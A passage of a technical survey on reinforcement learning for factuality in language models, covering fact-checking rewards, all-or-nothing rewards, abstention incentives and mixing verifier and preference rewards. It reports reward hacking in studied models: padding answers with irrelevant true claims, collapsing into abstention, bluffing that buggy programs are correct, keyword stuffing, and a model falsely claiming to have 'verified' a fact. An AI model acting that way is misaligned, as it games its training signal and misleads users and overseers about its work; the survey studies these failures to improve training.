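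To check the last step, the verdict, two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A policy trained on these verdicts would seldom be rewarded for a false claim, but it would learn to avoid some true ones, especially those that are hard to look up.

FActScore's automatic version has a reported error rate below 2 percent. That figure is the difference between the average human score and the average automatic score over many answers, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In training, each answer gets its own score, so the mistakes add noise to the reward even if they cancel on average.

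Checking is also slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to check one biography. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on commercial models to check 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, and then trained open models to do the work more cheaply. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore took about 100 seconds to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, using 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to judge the claims. The paper replaces these steps with a single 8-billion-parameter model that reads the answer and the search results together and lists claims and verdicts in one pass. This model is 6.6 times faster, and its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. It found the same claim and gave the same verdict as VeriScore in 66 percent of cases.

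### Scoring answers before training

The early studies avoided the delay by checking in advance. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, generated ten short biographies of each of several hundred people and scored them with FActScore. They paired the biographies of each person, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and trained a model on the pairs with DPO. Its error rate was 58 percent lower on biographies and 40 percent lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. The researchers used FActScore both to choose the preferred biographies and to grade the results, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks in its scoring.

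Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without an outside source. They turned each claim into a question, had a language model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. Training on the FActScore pairs increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones. Training on the scores made without a source came close to doing both but did not. A model's consistency therefore provides much of the same information as a search, at least for well-known people and common illnesses.

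*FLAME* (2024) extended the approach to a general assistant. It used fact-checked pairs only for requests that call for facts, and ranked answers to other requests by how well they followed instructions. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the system, it scored higher on biographies than the original. But it won only 37.7 percent of comparisons with a model trained the same way without the fact-checks, against 51.2 percent in the original paper. The team had to use different reward models and a different judge, which may explain part of the drop.

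A preferred answer can contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes them more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. But with any fixed set of pairs, the checker never scores the new answers that the policy starts to give during training.

### Checking answers during training

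In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta study first released in 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore inside the training loop. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 example answers, each preceded by a written chain of reasoning. They then used a variant of GRPO on about 4,000 other questions, with four answers to each. At two minutes each, scoring those 16,000 answers one after another would have taken 22 days.

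Their version of VeriScore makes the same kinds of calls but runs them in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer. The speed also came from hardware, since the checker ran on 32 high-end graphics cards, nearly as many as the 40 that trained and ran the policy.

The reward for a properly formatted answer was

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW,

where S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's own, and 0 otherwise. The judge was the starting model itself, which wrote an answer and then compared the two. A badly formatted answer earned −1. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison was worth about as much as ten points of precision.

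The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also changes what the policy learns. An answer with a single supported claim scores 1/2, or 0.5, while one with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 20/31, or about 0.65, despite its ten unsupported claims. Rewarding precision commonly leads a policy to write just one safe sentence, but here even the "precision" term discourages that.

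Chen and colleagues then trained models with different parts of the reward switched on. The table shows averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the starting model:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
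| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the judge more often chose the starting model's answers. Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had padded them with correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question.

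In one of their early experiments, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would give this answer a high score because it contains many claims and nearly all of them are true, but the user learns almost nothing about Leon Wildes.

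The relevance judge largely fixed the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, though it didn't win on every question set. On Factory, a set of especially hard questions, precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8 percent, the largest gain of the six sets, but the win rate was 47.1 percent.

Another model was trained with DPO on pairs that differed in precision but were similar in length. Its precision was 67.8 percent, almost the same as the main model's, but it won only 37.8 percent of comparisons. The DPO pairs took no account of relevance, so a fairer test of checking answers live during training is to compare DPO with the model trained with live checking for precision alone, which won 43.5 percent. By that measure, live checking accounts for about 6 of the 17 points between DPO and the main model, and the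 relevance judge for the other 11.

The policy couldn't search the web as it answered. Much of what it learned seems to be which details to leave out. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits, and the trained model gave neither. The trained model's reasoning also included a claim to have "verified" the hospital's address before, which it could not have done. VeriScore checked only the final answer, so the reward didn't discourage false statements in the reasoning.

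Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore to grade the finished models, though it ran on different language models than it had during training. Because of the cost, they did not have people check the answers. They acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to producing answers that VeriScore scores highly.

### Other models and a shorter run

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as a baseline. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 68.0, but it added less than two points on Qwen3-14B and slightly lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The weak Qwen results could reflect poor tuning, since teams often tune baselines less carefully than their own methods. But the same recipe worked on Llama, so the benefit may depend on the starting model.

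Their own method instead used VeriScore to prepare training examples. It labelled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrote the answer to remove whatever depended on unreliable steps. Models trained on these examples beat those trained with VeriScore as the reward in all four cases, and the Llama-3.1-8B version scored 71.8. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5 helped write the examples, but it shows that a fact-checker can also be useful for preparing training data.

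Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including Meta's, but could not fully reproduce any of them. Their run of Meta's method raised precision on biographies only from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, and the number of supported claims fell. But they used a tenth of the published amount of training and trained only a small set of added parameters. The reward barely changed during the run, so the result is weak evidence about how well the full method works.

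Their evidence about irrelevant claims is more useful. They found that Meta's reward rises as an answer includes more claims that are true but don't address the question, even with the relevance judge included. Such claims appeared in 36 percent of the biographies from their Meta-style model, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers. The highest was 46 percent. The reward clearly allows padding, but this short run doesn't show that it caused any.

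### Replacing the search with a reward model

Once a checker has labelled enough claims, a developer can train a reward model on the labels and stop searching for evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues did this at Baidu in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They sampled eight answers to each training question from the model they planned to train, extracted the claims and had a 72-billion-parameter model check them against Wikipedia. For their 14-billion-parameter model, the evidence supported about 552,000 claims, refuted 26,000 and left 115,000 unsettled.

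They filtered the supported claims into a checklist of about 11 facts for each question and rewarded the policy for covering those facts without contradicting them. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness reward model, which is given a claim without evidence and estimates how likely it is to be true. An answer's truthfulness reward is the average over its claims.

On test sets with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the truthfulness model agreed with the checker 82 to 83 percent of the time, depending on model size. The checker's verdicts may themselves be wrong. Most of the ability was there before training, since the same models agreed with the checker 78 to 82 percent of the time when given only a few examples in the prompt. This fits the finding by Tian and colleagues that a model's consistency is a good guide to which of its claims are true.

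Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B with several rewards. LongFact and Factory are two of their benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 judged the win rates against the starting model:

| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 68.5% | – | – |
| Live FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | 54.7% | 35.9% |
| Learned truthfulness, no checklist | 69.6% | 79.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
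| Learned truthfulness and checklist | 61.2% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

The middle two rows come closest to directly comparing a live check with a reward model trained on a checker's labels. The learned reward produced much higher precision, even when measured by FActScore itself, possibly because it gives each claim a probability. A probability gives the policy more information than a yes or no and doesn't depend on what a search happens to find. But the judge preferred answers from the policy trained with live checks, and on a third benchmark the policy trained with the learned reward left out many more facts. Both rewards seem to have pushed the policy towards saying less, and the learned reward seems to have pushed it harder.

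The full method did best overall, largely because of the checklist. In a second set of runs, which started from a model already trained to reason, Li and colleagues also tried a live FActScore reward with a bonus for the number of claims. Its score on a version of F1@K was 0.685 on LongFact, compared with 0.692 for the full method, and 0.247 on Factory, compared with 0.242. The full method still led by five to nine points in win rate. Once both rewards encouraged the policy to say enough, it mattered much less whether the truth signal came from a search or a trained network.

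Scoring with the learned reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for live FActScore. Preparing the checklists and reward models took about 20 hours, which the faster scoring would offset after about 78 steps.

Despite the savings, the truthfulness model has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues left unsettled claims out of its training data, although these outnumbered refuted claims four to one. Invented details about obscure subjects are often unsettled because no source contradicts them. The labels are also based on a single copy of Wikipedia, so the model would keep rewarding an outdated dose until someone relabelled the claims and retrained it.

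## Should one factual error cost an answer its whole reward?

Most of the fact-checking rewards described so far give partial credit, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one still gets most of the reward. A stricter design gives 1 if the checker finds no errors and 0 if it finds any. In the study that introduced it, this design reduced false claims somewhat more than a graded reward did, and harmed the general quality of the answers much less. But the two rewards also used different fact-checking methods, and another team that tried both found almost no difference. An all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers and "I don't know", so something else in training has to limit both.

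### One contradiction and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call their design a binary retrieval-augmented reward. (This is not the Meta team that ran VeriScore during training, whose first author is also named Chen.) They took real user requests from WildChat that call for facts. For each one, they searched Google using the answer already in the dataset and saved up to ten web pages.

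During training, the policy generates eight answers to each request. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares them with the answer. The reward is 0 if any passage contradicts the answer and 1 otherwise. Because the Qwen3 model checks the whole answer at once instead of each claim separately, the system runs two to four times as fast as one that uses VeriScore.

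The verifier checks only for contradictions. Its instructions say that omissions are not errors and that claims missing from the passages are acceptable unless something there conflicts with them. If the health assistant writes that antibiotics clear up strep throat within an hour, it earns no reward if even one passage says recovery takes days. An invented statistic about strep throat in one small town would probably pass, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported.

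A full, correct answer and a single safe sentence both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor the full answer. Chen and colleagues rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model, which already writes full answers.

They trained Qwen3-8B with several different signals:

| Training signal | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
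| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on the judge's scores made long answers less accurate. In one example from the paper, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Both fact-checking rewards improved accuracy a lot, but VeriScore lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the binary reward lowered it by less than one point.

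The binary reward's three-point lead over VeriScore on long answers comes almost entirely from biographies. On the other test, which covers a wider range of subjects, the two were nearly equal, at 29.2 and 29.5 percent. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward had a larger lead on long answers (37.7 against 46.9 percent), but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only about three points. If anything, the evaluation favoured VeriScore because, like VeriScore, it split answers into claims and looked for evidence to support each one.

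After training with the binary reward, the model's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction came from incorrect claims, which fell by about 16 per biography.

The comparison of general quality is less reliable. Chen and colleagues say they stopped training if a model's score fell by more than 10 percent on any general benchmark, but the VeriScore model they report is 23 percent below the starting model on AlpacaEval. An earlier version of that model might have offered a better trade-off. They also used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop and to report how well each model kept its abilities, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

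### Was it the all-or-nothing form?

An all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive for the padding described in the previous section. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, also warns about this padding. Adding ten trivial true claims to an answer with two false claims out of ten lowers its error rate from 20 to 10 percent, but both errors remain. Under an all-or-nothing reward, both versions receive no reward.

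Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing parts of the reward, although they plot the results without giving exact numbers. The closest comparison used the same passages and verifier, but the verifier gave a score from 0 to 10 for its confidence that the answer had no errors. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. This comparison is the best evidence that the all-or-nothing form helps, since little else changed.

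They also tried two modified versions of VeriScore. One rewarded the share of claims that no passage contradicted, and the policy produced accurate but less relevant statements, so checking only for contradictions is not enough to prevent padding. The other gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and it also reduced answer quality. But an answer could pass that test with half its claims unsupported, so we can infer little from it about a reward that allows no errors.

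The missing experiment would train with a version of VeriScore that rewards an answer only if the evidence supports every claim. It would probably fail, because the policy would almost never get a reward. In the human check of VeriScore's search results mentioned earlier, the results supported 55 percent of claims and contradicted 3 percent. If those rates applied independently to each claim, an answer with 30 claims would have no contradicted claims 40 percent of the time, but all 30 would be supported only about once in 60 million answers. An all-or-nothing reward for long answers may work only if the checker doesn't penalize claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

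Luo and colleagues, who had mixed results with VeriScore, also tried the binary reward and found little difference between the two. On each of four models, average F1@K was within 0.7 points of the VeriScore result, and Qwen3-8B barely changed with either reward.

F1@K rewards both precision and the number of supported claims, but that doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B failed to improve. With K = 20, going from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1@K from about 35 to 51. In Luo and colleagues' run, Qwen3-8B's score on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1. Their training doesn't seem to have produced the selective pruning that Chen and colleagues saw, perhaps because they used different prompts or put less effort into tuning a baseline. Until someone finds the reason, developers shouldn't assume that the original gains will carry over to their own models.

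### Long answers have more ways to fail

Suppose each claim a model makes is true 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the checker catches every error. An answer with five claims then earns the reward 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and one with 30 claims earns it 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). The short answer is rewarded about 14 times as often, even though each of its claims is no more likely to be true.

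This changes how the policy writes even if training works perfectly. Suppose the starting model gives the short answer 10 percent of the time and the long one 90 percent. With a very small KL penalty, the ideal policy is the starting model conditioned on passing, and 61 percent of its answers are short. With a KL weight of 0.5, 29 percent are short.

Removing a claim that is 90 percent likely to be true raises an answer's chance of passing by about a ninth, while removing one that is 50 percent likely doubles it. Dropping the claims least likely to be true therefore raises the expected reward most, which fits the pattern in the biographies. But dropping any uncertain claim raises it somewhat, however useful the claim is. For the health assistant, the dose may be the detail the user most needs and also the one most likely to be wrong.

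Long answers are also harder to learn from. If every answer in a group of eight has 30 claims, all eight fail 71 percent of the time, and GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a fact-checking agent, argues that this will happen in any task where an output has several required parts and the model can't reliably get them all right. It gives partial credit for good intermediate work, so answers that miss the full target still differ in reward.

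Chen and colleagues saw the preference for short answers when they varied the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.001, the policy earned high rewards by writing brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. This didn't happen with a weight of 0.003. In their main experiments, they used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the right weight seems to depend on the model.

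Both weights are tiny compared with a reward of 1, and in theory the ideal policy under either would almost never fail the check. The larger weight therefore probably slowed the drift towards short answers without changing where it would end. If so, a longer run could bring the problem back, and the choice of when to stop matters.

*From Refuse to Richness* tested a stricter reward that pays 1 only if a judge finds no unsupported sentence in the answer. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. They then compared this reward with two others on Qwen3-4B:

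| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

The support-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model covered fewer of the points that a good answer should include. The overall drop in coverage overstates the reward's effect, because on one of the four factual tests, biographies written without sources, coverage collapsed under every reward, even the one that rewarded only coverage. Without that test, the support-only reward lowered coverage from about 48 to 43 percent. The damage to creative writing is harder to discount, since the model's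 win rate there halved.

The reward in the third row is a compromise. It gives half the total for having no unsupported sentence, 40 percent for covering the key points and 10 percent for beating the starting model's answer. One error therefore removes half of the reward, but the policy can still earn the rest. Training with this reward lost most of the gain in fully supported answers, but it improved on the starting model in every column. A developer who cares more about errors could give the first part a larger weight, though the paper doesn't test how the weights affect the results.

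### When "I don't know" pays

For short questions, the main alternative to a wrong answer is no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *w*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average, so it pays only when

*p* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

With *w* = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 percent sure, and with *w* = 9, more than 90 percent. With *w* = 0, it should always guess. Most tests of language models use *w* = 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that when a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response. They reviewed the benchmarks on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

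The binary reward of Chen and colleagues has the opposite bias, because "I don't know" contradicts no passage and always earns 1. An answer can at best match that, so the reward alone never favors answering. The KL penalty keeps the policy answering. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, answers incorrectly 60 percent of the time and abstains 10 percent of the time. The ideal policy removes the wrong answers and keeps the other two in the same ratio, so it answers correctly 75 percent of the time and abstains 25 percent of the time. If the starting model never gets a question right, the ideal policy always abstains.

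Qwen3-8B changed in roughly this way. The table shows its results when it had the option of saying "I don't know", with some of the figures worked out from the rates that Chen and colleagues report. PopQA asks about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions:

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% | 22.3% |
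| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% | 60.9% |

On PopQA, the share of questions the model answered correctly fell by about two points, while the share it answered wrongly fell by 44. If it had skipped questions at random, it would have got only about 10 percent right. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before on both tests, so it hadn't forgotten what it knew.

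Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, set the value of abstaining directly. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions and gave it search results to read:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
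| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The starting model got 48.8 percent right and 43.5 percent wrong, so all four versions improved on it. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by less than four points. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best setting, but they measure success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what that setting trains for. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the last row would score highest. The right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a medical assistant should probably use a higher one than a quiz game.

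The choice of checker mattered even more. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to compare each answer with the reference answer. When they used a simple rule-based matcher instead, the trained model answered 3.6 percent of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest.

They attribute this to the language model's better handling of partly correct answers and subtle errors. The threshold suggests a more specific explanation. If a matcher rejects half of all correct answers because of their wording, a model that is right 60 percent of the time is scored as right only 30 percent of the time. That is below the 50 percent it needs, so it learns to abstain and looks cautious, even though it would answer most questions correctly.

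### Abstention as a habit

The threshold describes what the model should do on each question, but training may teach it a more general habit. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so answering earned more on average than saying "I don't know" if the penalty was below 2.34.

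With penalties below that level, the model kept answering almost everything, including most of the problems on which it was too unreliable for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. With a penalty four times as high, it abstained on at least 99 percent of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. An ideal policy would have kept answering those. The model seems to have learned whether answering was better than abstaining on average across problems, rather than which problems to answer.

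With a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the threshold, the model still answered 94 percent of problems. Before the model gave up answering, training had improved its maths enough to raise its accuracy above the 75 percent that this penalty required. A developer could therefore start with a mild penalty and raise it as the model improves.

The KL penalty may not prevent a collapse into abstention. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses an idealised version of training in which abstaining earns 0 and errors earn a negative reward. As the policy approaches total abstention, it produces hardly any answers for the reward to act on, and the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model also fades. The paper finds that a true KL penalty allows collapse more easily than a penalty on parameter changes, which some theoretical work uses instead. A developer should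 therefore track the abstention rate during training, even though the KL penalty kept Qwen3-8B answering.

A developer can also have the model state its confidence instead of choosing between an answer and silence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

correct − (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and confidence is between 0 and 1. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10 percent confidence earns −0.01. The model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right, and it earns more as that chance improves. Damani and colleagues report that this improved both accuracy and the match between stated confidence and results. The model still answers every question, so wrong answers remain, but the health assistant could withhold any answer below a chosen confidence. The developer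 could then change that cutoff without retraining the model.

### Claims that the checker can't test

A checker that only looks for contradictions also rewards claims it cannot test. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this problem using a model that had to decide whether a computer program was correct or buggy. If it answered "buggy", it also had to supply an input that made the program fail, which a computer could verify. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

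For a program with a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always pays, while looking for the bug pays only if the model finds an input that works. In the simplest case, training favours honesty when

success rate × reward for a verified bug > reward for saying "correct".

A 3-billion-parameter coding model received a reward of 0.3 for calling a program correct, even if the program had a bug. At the start of training, it succeeded in 73.5 percent of its attempts to find a bug. When the reward for a verified bug was 0.388, looking for one therefore earned 0.285 on average, slightly less than calling the program correct. Within 20 training steps, the model went from flagging 66 percent of buggy programs to flagging none. When the reward was 0.817, the model ended up flagging 74 percent. At 1.225, it flagged 93 percent of buggy programs but called only 45 percent of correct programs correct, down from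 80 percent.

A reward for honesty that starts slightly too low can still keep a model honest if it comes from a working checker, because the model gets better at the honest task as it trains. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving at the honest task and giving it up. They tested it on logic puzzles by comparing a real checker with a lottery that gave rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both started with an average reward for honesty that was 5 percent too low. In all four runs with the checker, the share of honest answers fell, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent, while honest answers almost disappeared in all four lottery runs.

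The models that collapsed on these puzzles had learned to bluff, but they still held the information they had stopped reporting. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart afterwards. These experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and runs of at most 200 steps, so larger models may behave differently.

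The binary reward for factuality has a similar gap. "Many people feel better after some rest" will never contradict a medical source, while "most colds last seven to ten days" might. Since both can earn at most 1, the vague statement is the safer choice. An invented detail is also safe if it is too obscure to appear in any saved page.

The results so far don't show Qwen3-8B taking much advantage of this. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the model trained with the binary reward gave more specific guidance than the one trained with VeriScore. Their evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, and the share of such claims fell, so the model trained with the binary reward hadn't simply replaced false claims with untestable ones. But 37.5 percent of the claims in its long answers still lacked support, and the training check could not penalise those that its saved pages never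 mentioned.

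## What happens when rules and preference rewards are trained together?

Many developers train on both a fact-checker and a learned reward model, because a fact-checker doesn't measure whether an answer is kind or clear, and a reward model is unreliable for checking facts such as drug doses. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists QwQ and Kimi k1.5 among the models whose developers combined verifiers with learned reward models. Meta's factuality reward with its relevance judge and OpenAI's rule-based rewards were similar mixtures.

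Training on checks alone can damage qualities that the checks don't measure. Adding a preference reward repairs much of the damage but usually makes the checked behaviour somewhat worse. A gate can stop a high preference score from making up for a failed check, but few experiments fairly compare gating with summing the two scores.

### Rules first, preferences later

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early way of dividing training between rules and learned rewards. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with rewards computed only by programs, which checked the final answers to maths problems, ran code against tests and checked the format. Correctness and format counted equally. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. R1-Zero's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6 to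 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It was also weak at writing and answering open questions.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand example answers in a conversational style. To help reduce language mixing, it then repeated the reinforcement learning with another rule-based reward, for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency got steadily worse without this reward. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

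DeepSeek added preference rewards last. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 had judged, and a safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. These models scored answers to general requests, while programs still scored maths and code. DeepSeek therefore didn't have to weigh pleasantness against correctness when scoring maths answers.

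The two kinds of training still interfered with each other, because they changed the same policy. DeepSeek found that the helpfulness reward could keep rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. It used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. That decline is a good reason to keep preference training short, but it doesn't show that preference training must come last.

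StepFun, another Chinese developer, used the same order for a 10-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes 600 rounds of training on checkable tasks, followed by 300 rounds of preference training on prompts with no checkable answer.

### Four ways to combine two scores

Sorting prompts in this way doesn't help with a health question, where the answer should be both true and kind. The developer then has to combine two scores for the same answer. The table uses invented scores for three answers to the question about antibiotics and colds. The gate pays the preference score only if the evidence supports every claim, and the last column ranks answers by truth, using the preference score only to break ties:

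| Answer | Supported claims | Preference score | Sum | Product | Gate | Truth first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, half its claims wrong | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3rd |
| Friendly, a fifth of its claims wrong | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.52 | 0 | 2nd |
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1st |

The warm answer has the highest sum, even though half of it is wrong. The friendly one has the highest product, because multiplication favours answers that do fairly well on both scores. The plain answer comes first under both the gate and the truth-first ranking. The gate gives the other two answers zero, while the ranking still places the one with fewer errors higher.

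With different weights, the sum could favour any of the three answers. If truth counts *w* times as much as preference, the warm answer wins when *w* is below 1.17, the friendly one wins between 1.17 and 1.25, and the plain one wins above that. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the term "advantage priority inversion" for cases where a secondary goal overturns the preference set by the main one. Multiplying the scores can go wrong in the same way. If the reward model starts to overrate warmth and gives the warm answer 1.1, that answer's product rises to 0.55 and it wins. The gate and the truth-first ranking would still favour the plain answer.

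When the check is pass-or-fail, the product and the gate are the same. Both also need preference scores above zero, which a reward model doesn't guarantee. If the reward model scored the plain answer −2, a gate that scores failing answers 0 would favour the false answers, unless the developer rescaled the scores first.

Giving the secondary reward a small weight may not keep its influence small either. Suppose the policy writes four wrong answers to the cold question, and one earns 0.1 for its friendly tone. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the friendly answer affects the update just as much as if it had earned 0.01 or 1. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the weight cancels whenever a group has no correct answers and only two levels of reward. Such groups are common while correct answers are rare. If a gate withheld the reward for tone from wrong answers, all four would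 earn zero and the group would have no effect on the update.

### What instruction checks did to general quality

Instructions such as "mention this word at least three times" are easy for a program to check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu 3 with GRPO to follow them. The model had already been through preference training. They tested it on IFEval, whose types of instruction also appeared in training, and on IFBench, a new test with 58 types that did not. Later they added a preference reward:

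| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Instruction checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Instruction checks and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks alone greatly improved instruction-following but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, by 12 points. Scores on tests of maths, knowledge and reasoning changed by about two points or less. GPT-4.1 also rated the starting model higher than the trained one on how well its answers dealt with the underlying request, ignoring the extra instructions.

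In one example of this failure, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model filled its answer with repetitions of the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem.

To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues also scored the answers with an existing reward model. An answer that passed a check gained 1 point if its preference score was above 7, which was about average, and lost 0.5 points otherwise. Answers that passed no check got no bonus. With one instruction worth 1 point, a good answer that follows it scores 2, a poor answer that follows it scores 0.5, and an answer that ignores it scores 0 however good it is.

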